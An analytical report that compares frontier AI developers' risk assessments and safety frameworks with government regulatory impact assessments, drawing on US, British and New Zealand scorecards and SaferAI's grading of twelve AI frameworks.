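# Do frontier AI risk assessments repeat the failures of regulatory impact assessment?

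## The two kinds of assessment and the four failures to look for

A regulatory impact assessment (RIA) is a government body's written analysis of a rule it proposes. It sets out the problem, the alternatives, and the expected costs and benefits. American presidents have required agencies to analyse major rules since 1974, and by 2021 every member country of the OECD had adopted the practice.

A frontier AI risk assessment is a written judgement of how much severe harm a highly capable ("frontier") AI model could cause and whether the safeguards are enough. Developers write most of these assessments, about their own models, though governments have begun to write some too. They are much newer than regulatory impact assessments (RIAs), which auditors and economists have graded for decades, repeatedly finding the same few faults. We can investigate whether the AI assessments share those faults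 if the two kinds of document are similar enough and the faults leave evidence that a reader can find.

### What a regulatory impact assessment contains

The steps are much the same in most countries. Suppose a government is considering a rule to limit smoke from factory boilers. The analyst first defines the problem by stating whom the smoke harms and why the market and existing law have not dealt with it. The analyst then sets the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. If the boilers emit 100 tonnes a year today, owners replacing old equipment might bring that down to 70 anyway. A rule that brought it down to 60 would therefore cut emissions by 10 tonnes. An analyst who measured from today's level would wrongly credit the rule with a cut of 40.

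Then the analyst lists alternatives (a tighter limit, a looser one, a tax, no rule at all) and estimates the costs and benefits of each against the same baseline. Hahn and Dudley (2007), in *How Well Does the U.S. Government Do Benefit-Cost Analysis?*, distinguish two levels of precision. An agency quantifies a benefit when it counts it in some unit, such as tonnes or lives, and monetises it when it also puts a price on that unit. Calculating net benefit, which is benefits minus costs, requires both in money. An agency that can count the lives a rule would save but will not price them can still report cost-effectiveness, such as dollars per life saved. Finally, the analyst explains why one option is better than the others and how somebody will check some years later whether the rule had the predicted effects.

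Much of this was already in place in the 1970s. *Executive Order 12044* (Carter, 1978) required a short statement of the problem, the main alternatives, the economic consequences of each and the reasons for the choice for any rule with an effect on the economy of $100 million a year or more. It also required a plan for evaluating significant rules after they were issued. It did not mention a baseline.

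Reagan went further in 1981 with Executive Order 12291, which told agencies to regulate only if the benefits to society outweighed the costs. *The Quality and Use of Regulatory Analysis in 2008*, a study from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, recounts that the order also centralised the review of rules. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), carried out the reviews. In *Executive Order 12866*, Clinton (1993) replaced Reagan's order and softened the test by requiring that benefits "justify" costs, which leaves more room for effects nobody can price. The order also names "the alternative of not regulating" among the options to assess, which comes close to requiring a baseline.

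OMB's Circular A-4, from 2003, tells agencies how to do the analysis. OMB revised it in 2023 but withdrew the revision in February 2025, so the 2003 text is back in force (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). Clinton's order also remains formally in force, but *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) describes how the second Trump administration has worked around it. Agencies must now identify and repeal rules they judge unlawful, with no benefit-cost analysis, and an OMB memo of October 2025 sets a presumptive 14-day review period for the clearest cases.

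Clinton's order gives OIRA power mostly over when a rule can be published. An agency sends OIRA the draft of a significant rule with the analysis, and cannot publish the rule during the review, which normally lasts up to 90 days. OIRA may send the rule back with written reasons. After the rule is published, the agency must identify what changed since it sent OIRA the draft and which changes OIRA suggested, and OIRA must release the documents the two exchanged. Outsiders can therefore sometimes see whether the review changed anything.

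Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee has a narrower job. It judges the evidence in a department's assessment, not whether the policy is a good idea. It gives a red rating, "not fit for purpose", if it finds the rationale, the identification of options or the case for the preferred option insufficient. It also grades the summary of impacts and the plan for monitoring, but those grades cannot make the rating red. If a first draft looks poor, the committee normally sends an initial review notice and lets the department try again. The committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) reports that 70% of assessments were green at first submission and 95% after scrutiny. British departments also have a legal duty to review rules after they take effect, but they often fail to do so. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations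 to review regulations*, counted 40 overdue reviews in November.

### What a frontier AI risk assessment contains

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, surveys the policies of twelve developers. An assessment under such a policy starts from a threat scenario, which is a plausible way the model could lead to a catastrophe. The most common scenarios involve AI helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or automating AI research.

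Testers then measure whether the model has the capabilities the scenario requires. For biology, they may score its answers against those of experts, or run an uplift trial, which compares novices who attempt a task with the model's help to people who work without it. A test that doesn't draw out the model's full ability makes the model look safer than it is. Seven of the twelve developers promise to draw out that full ability during testing.

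The developer compares the result with a threshold, a level of capability or risk at which it has said it will act. In the version METR quotes, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A model that crosses the threshold needs safeguards before release, including measures against misuse by customers and security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. The developer then concludes whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development.

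Developers spread this material over several documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A system card comes out with a particular model and reports that model's tests and safeguards. In a periodic risk report, the developer argues how large the risk from its current models is. The closest government equivalent to a safety framework is an executive order or Circular A-4, because it sets out how to assess before there is anything to assess. System cards and risk reports are closer to RIAs. A study that grades frameworks therefore grades promises about method, and a developer with an excellent framework may still publish a thin system card.

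### Four failures and their signs

Each of the four failures below can occur in either kind of document, and each leaves something for a reader to look for.

| Failure | Sign in an RIA | Sign in a frontier AI risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Box-ticking | A required heading with nothing under it that bears on the choice, such as alternatives without their costs | Test scores with no word on what score would have crossed the threshold |
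| Post-hoc justification | The agency committed itself to the rule before finishing the analysis, and no option changed because of it | The developer fixed the release before the tests ended, or moved the threshold after seeing the results |
| Missing baseline | No account of the future without the rule, or one with no evidence behind it | A claim of little added risk that leaves out what the testers compared the model with |
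| Unverifiable claim | An estimate with no data, method or source that a reader could follow | A conclusion that rests on tests whose methods and results the developer keeps to itself |

Box-ticking means filling in every required part of an assessment without analysis that could support a decision. The Mercatus study gives the example of a 2008 rule on education benefits for American veterans. The Department of Veterans Affairs had to show what good the rule would do. It mainly answered that Congress had required it by law to provide the benefits, and it offered no measure of success and no evidence that veterans' education would improve. Because the required section had been filled in, a reader had to judge its content to see that the analysis couldn't support a decision.

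An assessment is a post-hoc justification when its author writes it to defend a decision already taken. Carter and Clinton both tried to prevent this through timing. Carter wanted alternatives examined "early in the decisionmaking process", and Clinton asked for analysis "developed as part of the agency's decision-making process". Dates are therefore the best sign, but they can mislead, because an agency may analyse a rule for a year, change it twice, and publish the paperwork late. The Mercatus researchers, who searched the documents for traces of influence, warned that economists may sway decisions behind the scenes without leaving any. Similarly, a developer might retrain a model after a bad result and never mention it. A post-hoc justification can also contain very good analysis, so it needs separating from box-ticking. Either can produce a performative assessment, one that satisfies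 the requirement but could not have changed the decision.

The Mercatus Center has tested RIAs for a missing baseline by scoring them from 0 to 5 on whether they describe the world without federal intervention, "not just now but in the future". An analysis scores 0 if its baseline is unclear or absent, and 1 if it asserts a baseline with no analysis or evidence. The AI counterpart is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline. The baseline for OpenAI's biology threshold is the tools available in 2021, and for Google DeepMind's it is a world without generative AI. Both describe a world before today's models, whereas an RIA's baseline extends into the future. A developer that compared its model with rivals' products already on sale would find a smaller marginal risk from the same test. It isn't obvious which comparison is right, but a reader needs to know which one the developer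 made, and whether its tests used the same baseline as its threshold.

An unverifiable claim is one that a competent outsider cannot check from the evidence disclosed. In its 2008 analysis of a rule on construction cranes, the US workplace safety agency OSHA said that "OSHA analysis" showed the rule would prevent accidents, but it documented little of that analysis. AI developers have a better reason than OSHA had to withhold evidence, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help somebody build a weapon. That justifies keeping details from the public, but the claim remains unverifiable unless the developer lets some outsider see the evidence in confidence.

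### Where the comparison holds and where it strains

The two kinds of assessment are most alike in who writes them. An agency and a developer each assess their own proposal, usually want it to go ahead, and have some duty to publish (a California statute now requires large developers to publish a framework). Hahn and Dudley suggest that government analysis is often poor because agency appointees are rewarded for issuing regulations, "not studying them". The reviewer isn't neutral either, because OMB is supposed to advance the president's priorities as well as secure sound analysis. Fraas and colleagues think those priorities can take precedence when the numbers are inconvenient. People inside an AI company probably feel similar pressure before a launch.

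Agencies and developers have different interests, though. An agency assesses a rule that binds other people, and if it is keen on the rule, it will be tempted to inflate benefits and play down costs. A developer assesses a product it profits from, and if it is keen on the model, it will be tempted to play down risk. The developer also has more control over the terms of its assessment. Presidents and OMB set the questions an agency must answer, while developers have mostly written their own frameworks, including the thresholds, and all twelve in METR's survey provide for updating them.

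The larger difference is the documents' purpose. Under Clinton's order, an agency should choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. A frontier AI risk assessment mostly addresses whether a severe risk is acceptable. To release a model above the High threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a condition that does not take the model's potential benefits into account. A risk assessment that doesn't estimate benefits may therefore still do what its developer promised, although the same omission would make an RIA defective. Government scorecards contain many items on monetised benefits, and it would be unfair to mark an AI developer down on them. Items on the baseline, evidence and alternatives apply better to AI risk assessments. For a model, the alternatives would be a later release, a release to fewer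 customers, or stronger safeguards.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has a more basic objection. In *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, written soon after the 2024 presidential election, he grants that impact assessment is plausibly sensible for narrow systems. A bank that trains a model to predict loan repayments knows what the model is for and that its lending data may reflect past discrimination. Ball contrasts this with a dentist who tries a general-purpose chatbot on some invoices. Within a minute, the chatbot has designed a new paperwork system, a pricing model and a legal brief. A law like Colorado's SB 205, which targets algorithmic discrimination, would require the dentist to write down the tool's purpose and intended uses before using it, but the dentist could only discover those uses by using it.

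Ball's argument is hard to answer in the dentist's case, but it has much less force against frontier AI risk assessments. Developers don't try to list a model's uses in these assessments. They consider a few severe harms and whether anyone could cause them with the model's help. Ball also says outright that he is not criticizing bills like SB 1047, the vetoed California bill on frontier models. The reply to Ball is weaker for developers that cover more harms. Cohere's and NVIDIA's policies both include unlawful discrimination, which Ball's argument does cover. Part of the Catch-22 also applies to every developer, because nobody has seen before release what the public will do with a model, and testers can miss a route to harm that users later find.

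### Ways of measuring quality

Hahn and Dudley distinguish three ways to judge how good an assessment is. One is the case study, in which experts closely examine one analysis, testing its data, assumptions and models. This is the best way to catch a wrong number or an unsupported claim, but its results are hard to generalise or replicate, and reasonable experts disagree.

Researchers can also compare the estimate made before a rule with one made after it took effect, but the two may differ because methods or available information changed. Such studies are scarce, since they are expensive and politicians gain little from them. For frontier AI, a year without a catastrophe would do little to test an assessment that put the chance at one in a thousand, because such a year is about as likely when the true chance is one in a hundred.

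A scorecard is a fixed list of questions for grading many assessments in the same way. Hahn and Dudley's had 79 yes/no items, such as whether an RIA monetised at least some benefits. Other researchers can repeat the exercise and should get the same answers. But yes/no items don't measure the quality of the analysis. The US Environmental Protection Agency's RIA for its ozone standard scored very well, although critics showed that its cost estimates lacked support and that it ignored the protection ozone gives against ultraviolet light. RIAs for rules that make companies disclose information tend to score badly however hard the agency tries, because the benefits are so hard to quantify. Even so, many items are so basic that a low score is fairly strong evidence of poor work, much stronger than a high score is of good work.

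The Mercatus researchers tried to avoid this problem by grading quality from 0 to 5 on twelve criteria, including whether the agency had used the analysis in its decision. They wanted to discourage treating analysis as a "check the box" exercise. This made the scoring more subjective, which they tried to limit by training the team together, having two people score each analysis and publishing notes on every score.

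These methods work much better for judging what is in a document than for establishing when its author reached a decision. Evidence of the timing has to come from dates, testimony from people who were present, and what the author stood to gain. For the baseline of an AI assessment, the most direct evidence is a controlled trial, because the group working without the model is the baseline. To learn which rules or institutions improve assessments, researchers need statistical studies of many assessments written under different arrangements. Governments have produced assessments in those numbers, but AI developers so far have not.

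## Scorecards of government impact assessments

Before 2000, most researchers who judged the quality of RIAs studied a few in great detail. In *Assessing Regulatory Impact Analyses* (2000), Hahn and colleagues graded 48 with a single checklist based on Clinton's order and OMB's guidelines. The RIAs covered major American rules on the environment, health and safety from April 1996 to July 1999. One researcher filled in the checklist for each rule, and a second checked the answers against the same documents. They rarely disagreed, because most items needed little judgement. For example, an agency got credit for discussing alternatives if it merely mentioned that there were some.

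Agencies still did badly. They calculated net benefits for only 29% of the rules, although Clinton's order required them to show that benefits justified costs. They discussed no alternatives for 27% of the rules, and quantified the costs and benefits of alternatives for only 31%. Only 56% of the rules came with an executive summary, which matters because an RIA often runs to hundreds of pages.

### Eighteen years of analysis at one agency

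Hahn and Dudley wanted to know whether agencies were getting better with practice. They studied only the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so that differences between agencies wouldn't affect the results, and applied their 79 questions to 74 of its RIAs from 1982 to 1999. The Reagan administration produced 27 of these, the first Bush administration 24 and the Clinton administration 23. The earlier study had included all the Clinton-era analyses, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

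The EPA put a money value on at least some costs in all 74 analyses. It quantified at least some benefits in more than 80% of them, but put a money value on at least some benefits in only about half. It gave no figure for net benefits in 69% of the analyses. In 35% it gave neither net benefits nor cost-effectiveness, so readers had no summary number for comparing the rule with anything else. It examined no alternatives in 14 of the 74 analyses.

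The analyses improved in some ways over the period and got worse in others. The share that gave a figure for net benefits rose from 26% under Reagan to 39% under Clinton, while the share that gave a dollar figure for the costs of alternatives fell from 78% to 43%. Hahn and Dudley tested statistically for a change in overall quality and found no strong evidence of one. With about 25 analyses per president, they could easily have missed a modest improvement. The early sample is also incomplete, because agencies didn't have to keep copies of old RIAs and there was no official public list until the mid-1990s. If the worst RIAs were the most likely to be lost, the Reagan years look better than they were. Still, a large improvement would probably have shown up, and none did under presidents of either party.

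### The Mercatus Report Card

The Mercatus Center's study of 2008 rules began a longer project, the Regulatory Report Card. *Evaluating the Quality and Use of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Ellig 2016) reports the project's results for 130 rules proposed from 2008 to 2013. These were all the "economically significant" rules from executive agencies that required or prohibited something and had cleared OIRA's review. A rule normally counts as economically significant if it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. The 130 rules were less than 1% of those agencies proposed in that period, but probably included the most expensive ones.

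In the first two years, the team also scored 40 budget rules, which carry out federal spending or revenue programmes. It stopped because most of those analyses were much worse than the analyses of other rules. The published averages therefore describe the kinds of rules that the government tends to analyse better.

The scorers graded the analysis that came with the proposed rule, not the final one. Ellig's reason is that an agency usually writes the first version while it is still developing the rule, whereas the final version is more likely to justify choices already made. The scale runs as follows:

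| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no relevant content |
| 1 | A perfunctory statement with little explanation or documentation |
| 2 | Some relevant discussion, with some documentation |
| 3 | Reasonably thorough analysis of some aspects |
| 4 | Reasonably thorough analysis of most aspects, or at least one best practice |
| 5 | Complete analysis of nearly everything, with at least one best practice |

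The team later regrouped its questions on the quality of analysis under four headings: the problem, the alternatives, the benefits and the costs. Scorers rated each analysis from 0 to 5 on several questions under each heading and averaged the ratings within each heading, so the maximum total was 20. The mean total was 10.7. Totals ranged from 2 to 18, and only one rule earned 18. Agencies did best on benefits, averaging 3.2 out of 5, and worst on showing that a problem existed and what caused it, averaging 2.2. OIRA had already reviewed every one of these rules, so the scores apply to analyses that had passed oversight rather than to agencies' first submissions.

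More than twenty people scored rules during the project, working in rotating pairs. They included Mercatus scholars, graduate students and, later, economics professors from other universities. Ellig reports that trained scorers gave consistent marks in tests of agreement. He also found no significant difference in scores between rules graded by two senior scholars and rules graded by one senior scholar and an assistant.

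The project's leaders went further in *A New Measure of the Quality of Regulatory Analysis*, published in The Regulatory Review, and said that training and audits avoid "any reviewer bias". That claim is too strong, because agreement between scorers shows that they applied the standard in the same way, but people trained by the same teachers can share a bias. Mercatus generally favours less regulation, and its scholars were sending agencies critical comments on proposed rules while the project ran. However, the scorers had to judge the analysis and not the rule, and anyone who suspects unfair marking can check the published notes.

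A harsh scorer would lower the average, so whether the true mean is 10.7 or 12 should not matter much. Differences in scores between parts of the same analysis are harder to explain by politics.

### What agencies fill in and what they leave thin

Ellig counted how many of the 130 rules treated each item reasonably thoroughly (a score of 4 or 5) and how many had little or no treatment of it (0 or 1). Some of his counts appear side by side here.

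| What the agency had to do | Reasonably thorough | Next to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Name the benefits it wants | 99 | 2 |
| Give evidence that the rule will produce them | 29 | 26 |
| Name some alternatives | 91 | 14 |
| Consider a wide range of alternatives | 25 | 34 |
| Estimate what people will spend to comply | 73 | 1 |
| Estimate costs from changes in behaviour | 15 | 54 |
| Name the problem | 55 | 33 |
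| Give evidence of the problem and its cause | 17 | 62 |

Under each heading, agencies were far better at identifying something than at supporting it with evidence or thinking it through. This gap appears for alternatives and benefits as well as for the evidence that a problem exists, which a sceptic of regulation might judge especially harshly.

In 2011, the Department of Justice proposed a rule to reduce rape in prisons. Its analysis documented the problem well and put a large monetary value on it, but offered weak evidence that the proposed standards would help. For that evidence, the department relied on an advisory commission that had collected accounts of assaults and asserted that certain practices would have prevented them. Ellig found little or no evidence in the commission's report that those practices had reduced rape in the prisons that used them.

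The older checklists show the same pattern. Agencies in the 2000 study mentioned alternatives for 73% of rules but quantified them for 31%. The EPA always put a monetary value on some costs, which it could often learn from the firms that would pay them, but did so for benefits only about half the time.

This pattern could reflect box-ticking, but it could also reflect honest difficulty, because evidence is harder to produce than a list of good intentions. The row on the range of alternatives helps distinguish these explanations. An agency that is willing to take the options seriously can consider a weaker standard, a stronger one and a tax without new data, though a statute sometimes rules options out. Most agencies named some alternatives but few considered a wide range, and a lack of data can't easily explain that.

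The results on openness were more mixed. The team scored openness for 108 rules, up to 2012. The documents were reasonably easy to find online for 67 of them, but only 29 had reasonably thorough documentation of the data, and only 30 of the models and assumptions. Very few had almost no documentation (six for data, seven for models). Most agencies gave some information about the sources of their numbers, but not enough for a reader to check them fully.

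### Official grades in Britain and New Zealand

In Britain and New Zealand, official bodies grade impact assessments. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee had reviewed more than 2,600 by the time it wrote *Impact Assessments* (2020), a paper on their recurring weaknesses. The committee found that departments tended to supply the required figures on costs to business, sometimes at the most basic level, and to neglect wider effects, such as those on competition or the environment. Its formal role at the time covered only effects on business, so departments may have worked hardest on what it could reject. The committee also listed several reasons for thin evidence, including that a minister may have favoured one option from the start, so nobody collected data on the others.

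*RPC examines how the quality of Government analysis has changed over time* (2025) compares the committee's ratings of assessments from before April 2022 with those since April 2024, covering 174 assessments in total. The share rated good or satisfactory on wider impacts fell from 75% to 59%, the lowest of the four areas. The share fell from 90% to 76% for cost-benefit analysis and from 84% to 71% for the rationale and options. It rose only for monitoring and evaluation plans, from 63% to 71%. A rating below satisfactory means the committee thought that part of the assessment gave inadequate support for a decision.

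Wider impacts fit the American pattern, since they take more work to estimate than the direct cost to a business. The falls are harder to interpret because Britain changed its framework for these assessments in 2023, so the earlier and later groups are not quite alike, and the committee may have become stricter.

The quality of impact assessments varies a good deal between departments. The Regulatory Policy Committee's figures from June 2026 cover 122 assessments since the 2023 change. The committee judged 60% of the housing ministry's first submissions unfit for purpose, along with half of the Home Office's and about one in seven from the transport department, which did best. But departments' rankings aren't very stable. In *RPC compares the quality of impact assessments submitted by government departments* (2025), the Department for Business and Trade shared first place, with 79% of its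 ratings good or satisfactory. Nine months later it was second from bottom on the parts of the assessment that don't count towards the red or green rating, with 32% of its ratings weak or very weak. The two comparisons cover different periods and different parts of the assessment, and the newer one includes departments with as few as five submissions. The housing ministry came near the bottom on both, which is better evidence of a real problem.

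Unlike the American scorecards, the British data cover drafts as well as final versions. Grading only the final versions, 95% of which were green, would give a much more favourable picture of how well departments analyse. A green rating is also a fairly low standard for Parliament's purposes. *Evidence Parliament can trust* (2026) recounts that a House of Lords committee that scrutinises legislation raised serious concerns, in a report called "Losing Impact", about the quality and timeliness of the evidence it gets from departments.

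In New Zealand, proposals sometimes reach Cabinet with no impact analysis at all. Ministers there must give Cabinet a regulatory impact statement, the local name for an RIA, with most proposals to change legislation. The Ministry for Regulation, in *Meeting Cabinet's impact analysis requirements* (2025), reported that Cabinet considered 28 proposals without the required statement in 2023, 30 in 2024 and 7 in the first quarter of 2025. Agencies produced 290 statements over the same period. So about 18% of the proposals that needed an analysis went to Cabinet without one, and the ministry called this "a persistent issue". The true share is probably somewhat lower, because the ministry counted only the statements that agencies had sent it to publish.

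Of the 290 statements that did exist, panels found that 128 met the standard, 145 partially met it and only 7 failed. The other 10 had no normal rating, in some cases because the government had waived the check for its 100-day plan. In a second report under the same title, covering April to September 2025, the Ministry for Regulation counted 105 statements and 9 cases where one was missing. Panels passed 41 in full and 61 in part, and failed 3. The share that fully met the standard fell from 50% in 2023 to 39% in this latest period.

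Even counting the documents was difficult. A February draft of the second report, which the ministry later released in *OIA Response Papers on impact analysis compliance and Telecommunications Review* (2026), put the number of missing statements at 11. The published report then gave the share of proposals with an analysis as 91.4%, though 105 out of 114 is 92.1%. The error is trivial, but a bigger problem is that the series won't continue in the same form. The business news outlet NBR reported in *Government issues advice to its agencies over good regulation* (2026) that in July 2026 New Zealand was due to replace the statements with "regulatory analysis summaries" for new legislation.

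New Zealand's panels fail 2% or 3% of statements, while Mercatus gave American agencies about half marks. Much of the difference is probably due to the pass mark. A New Zealand statement "partially meets" the standard if it is deficient in some areas but still good enough to inform a decision, and more than half of recent statements fall into that group. A researcher using a checklist would record each of those deficiencies. Pass rates from different graders therefore can't show which country writes better assessments, or how governments compare with AI developers. The warning about missing documents does apply to AI developers, because a study that grades system cards omits any model released without one.

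### What the scores can hide

The EPA's RIAs for its ozone standard and for its rule reducing lead in petrol both did very well on Hahn and Dudley's checklist. The economist Richard Morgenstern independently rated the lead RIA as high in quality, but the ozone RIA was flawed. Both included the right kinds of figures, and the checklist did not test whether the figures were sound, so some bad figures in the ozone RIA did not lower its score.

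An RIA can get credit on a checklist for quantifying benefits even when its estimate is implausible. In 2015 the US Department of Agriculture finalised a rule requiring inspection of catfish processing plants. A risk assessment had found only one salmonella outbreak in the previous 20 years that might have come from catfish. The department's RIA nonetheless predicted that the rule would prevent more salmonella illnesses than anyone had ever linked to catfish, because the analysts had assumed that the fish carry salmonella as often as chickens do.

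More careful questions would catch some of this, but they require the judgement that a checklist is supposed to avoid. In 2000, Hahn and colleagues' original list had an item on whether the agency considered the most important alternatives, which is much closer to what a decision-maker needs to know than whether it mentioned any. They left the item out of their published results because they worried it was too subjective. The Mercatus scale allows for that judgement, but Mercatus didn't assess the underlying science either, so a plausible analysis built on a bad study could still score well.

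Low scores can mislead too. This can happen with disclosure rules, such as one in the EPA sample that made more industries report their releases of toxic chemicals. It can also happen when an agency admits that a rule will have indirect costs but can't put a figure on them. On a checklist, that agency may look worse than one that never mentions such costs. Hahn and colleagues warned about this, and said the admission was arguably a sign of more thorough work.

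When Hahn and Dudley wrote, nobody had yet tested how well checklist scores match expert opinion. They thought the two were probably correlated, at least for low scores, and called for research to find out. The argument for trusting low scores is good, but it isn't based on measurement.

### Parker's objection to scorecards

In *Grading the Government*, Richard Parker, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, attacked a group of studies that had supplied critics of regulation with alarming figures for over a decade. One study put the cost of some rules at up to $72 billion per life saved. Another blamed irrational regulation for more than 60,000 deaths a year. In *The Empirical Roots of the 'Regulatory Reform' Movement* (2006), Parker argued that the errors in such work are inherent to "strictly numeric" scorecards, and that researchers should abandon them. He doesn't reject weighing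 costs against benefits, but in a shorter piece for the Center for American Progress, he argues that purely numerical methods can't do it rationally or fairly.

Such a tally can go wrong when a benefit has no dollar value. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year, prevents illness worth $30 million, and protects a wetland that nobody has priced. A researcher who adds up the money will record a loss of $20 million, which values the wetland at zero.

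Parker criticized scorecards that grade rules by adding up their costs and benefits. The main part of his objection doesn't apply to the checklists, which grade what the analysis contains. A researcher can say that the EPA left out net benefits without saying whether the rule was a good one. The two kinds of work overlap, though, because Hahn and colleagues also compared costs and benefits for the 31 rules in their sample for which the agency had given enough figures to calculate net benefits. Benefits exceeded costs for only half of those rules. The share was three-quarters where the agency had calculated net benefits itself and only a third where it had just supplied the figures.

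Agencies may leave out the comparison of costs and benefits when it would embarrass them. Hahn and Dudley consider this possibility, but they also offer a more innocent explanation that is close to Parker's point. An agency may leave out the comparison because it couldn't price the most important benefits, and a rule with unpriced benefits will seem to fail if someone else compares the figures. We can't tell from the figures alone which explanation is right.

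Parker's argument also has some force against the checklists' most quoted results. If important benefits are hard to price, a checklist that gives agencies credit for reporting net benefits in dollars will underrate some honest work. Hahn and Dudley reply that an estimate with caveats is more useful than none. Their data support a better reply, which is that the EPA did not always use numbers it already had. It priced some costs and some benefits in 39 of the 74 analyses, but in 16 of those it never subtracted one from the other. In 44 cases it calculated net benefits or cost-effectiveness for its own proposal and also considered an alternative, but in 10 of those it did neither calculation for any alternative. Two analyses counted the lives a rule would save but priced no benefits, although economists have studied for decades how to value a reduced risk of death.

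The 69% figure represents 51 analyses that did not report net benefits. In 16 of them, the EPA had monetary values for both costs and benefits but did not subtract the costs from the benefits, which is hard to excuse unless it thought the missing items would make the result meaningless. In the other 35, it had not put a monetary value on any benefits, and whether that was a failure depends on what the benefits were. Parker's objection applies to many of the 35 but few of the 16.

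A grader of AI risk assessments can use the same test. A developer that has published a threshold and reports a relevant test result has what it needs to compare the two, so it can't blame the difficulty of the evidence if it doesn't. The exception is a threshold so vague that no result could show whether a model had crossed it, and a grader should mark that down separately.

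## Scorecards of AI developers' frameworks and published assessments

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve resulting frameworks against 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The study is the closest AI counterpart to the Mercatus project, though it grades promises rather than finished analyses.

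The six authors did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risk. They took their criteria from an earlier paper led by one of them, Siméon Campos, which adapts practices from nuclear power, aviation and banking. SaferAI therefore set the criteria as well as giving the marks. It also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. The authors disclose this, and they give a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 marks, so readers can check whether they were generous to G42.

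### How the marks work

The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a developer looks for and whether it works out the steps by which a model could cause them. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the evidence that they work. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

The remaining dimension, risk analysis and evaluation, is the most technical. A developer should first state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. Then it should set thresholds in pairs, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards must work. For example, it might say that if a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, no more than 1% of attempts to get that help may succeed. Finally, it should show that a model that reaches the first threshold stays within the risk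 tolerance if its safeguards meet the second.

Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, criteria judged more important carry more weight. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial treatment, 50% for a moderate one, and 75%, 90% or 100% for better ones. A commitment worded "we may" scores lower than one worded "we will". The last column below shows what a developer would score if, for each criterion, it adopted the best provision found in any of the twelve frameworks.

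| Dimension | Median | Highest developer | Best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The equal weights affect the ranking. If the governance dimension were left out, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, and G42 would drop from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind. Every developer would score low under any weights, since none reached 50% in any dimension.

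One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything. This review should catch inconsistencies, but it is a weaker check than having two people score each dimension independently, because the reviewers started from a colleague's scores.

The sample also leaves out six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that made the promise in Seoul but had not published a framework. Scoring them zero would lower the median from 18% to about 14%.

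### What the frameworks leave out

All twelve developers scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Nine scored zero on having a way to find unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI promised a team for this in an early version of its framework but later dropped it. The median score was zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk and zero for having a management committee on risk. The median was 6% for measures against loss of control, which means people losing the ability to direct or stop a model.

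Every developer scored below 25% on risk tolerance. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is more precise than most, but OpenAI doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be before it became unacceptable. A reader couldn't tell whether OpenAI should release a model with a one in a thousand chance of causing it. No developer scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse.

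Developers did much better at describing how they decide whether to go ahead. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, usually because they stated who decides and on what basis. But only four scored 50% for committing to halt development if the safeguards fall short, and none scored higher.

As with agencies' RIAs, these gaps may reflect lack of effort or real difficulty. Stelling and colleagues suggest combining the best provisions to see which. Together these would score 75% in governance, so good practice exists but most developers haven't adopted it. In risk analysis they would score only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to calculate the chance that a model will help cause a catastrophe. This rough division seems right to me, although not all the zeros are on criteria that are difficult to meet.

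 A company needs no new science to appoint a risk officer, or to promise that it won't suppress an outside evaluator's findings.

### From promises to conduct

In its first scorecard, in 2024, SaferAI graded everything a developer had published, including system cards. It graded only frameworks in the second, because large companies publish more and system cards vary in depth even within one company. The marks are fairer as a result, but they can mislead, because a developer may do more in private than it promises or may break its promises. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack capability in xAI's draft framework, and xAI dropped them from the final version, published the next month.

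Other scorecards grade developers' conduct as well as their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has 33 indicators in six areas, and the website AI Lab Watch also grades a wide range of safety work. Both give credit for work such as safety research and system cards, and their results can differ a lot from scores for frameworks alone. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and that the AI Safety Index also put Google DeepMind ahead. On SaferAI's list, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Meta had written down concrete scenarios for how its models might cause a catastrophe, while Google DeepMind's framework relied more on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". For these two developers at least, a framework's score is therefore a poor guide to the rest of the developer's safety work.

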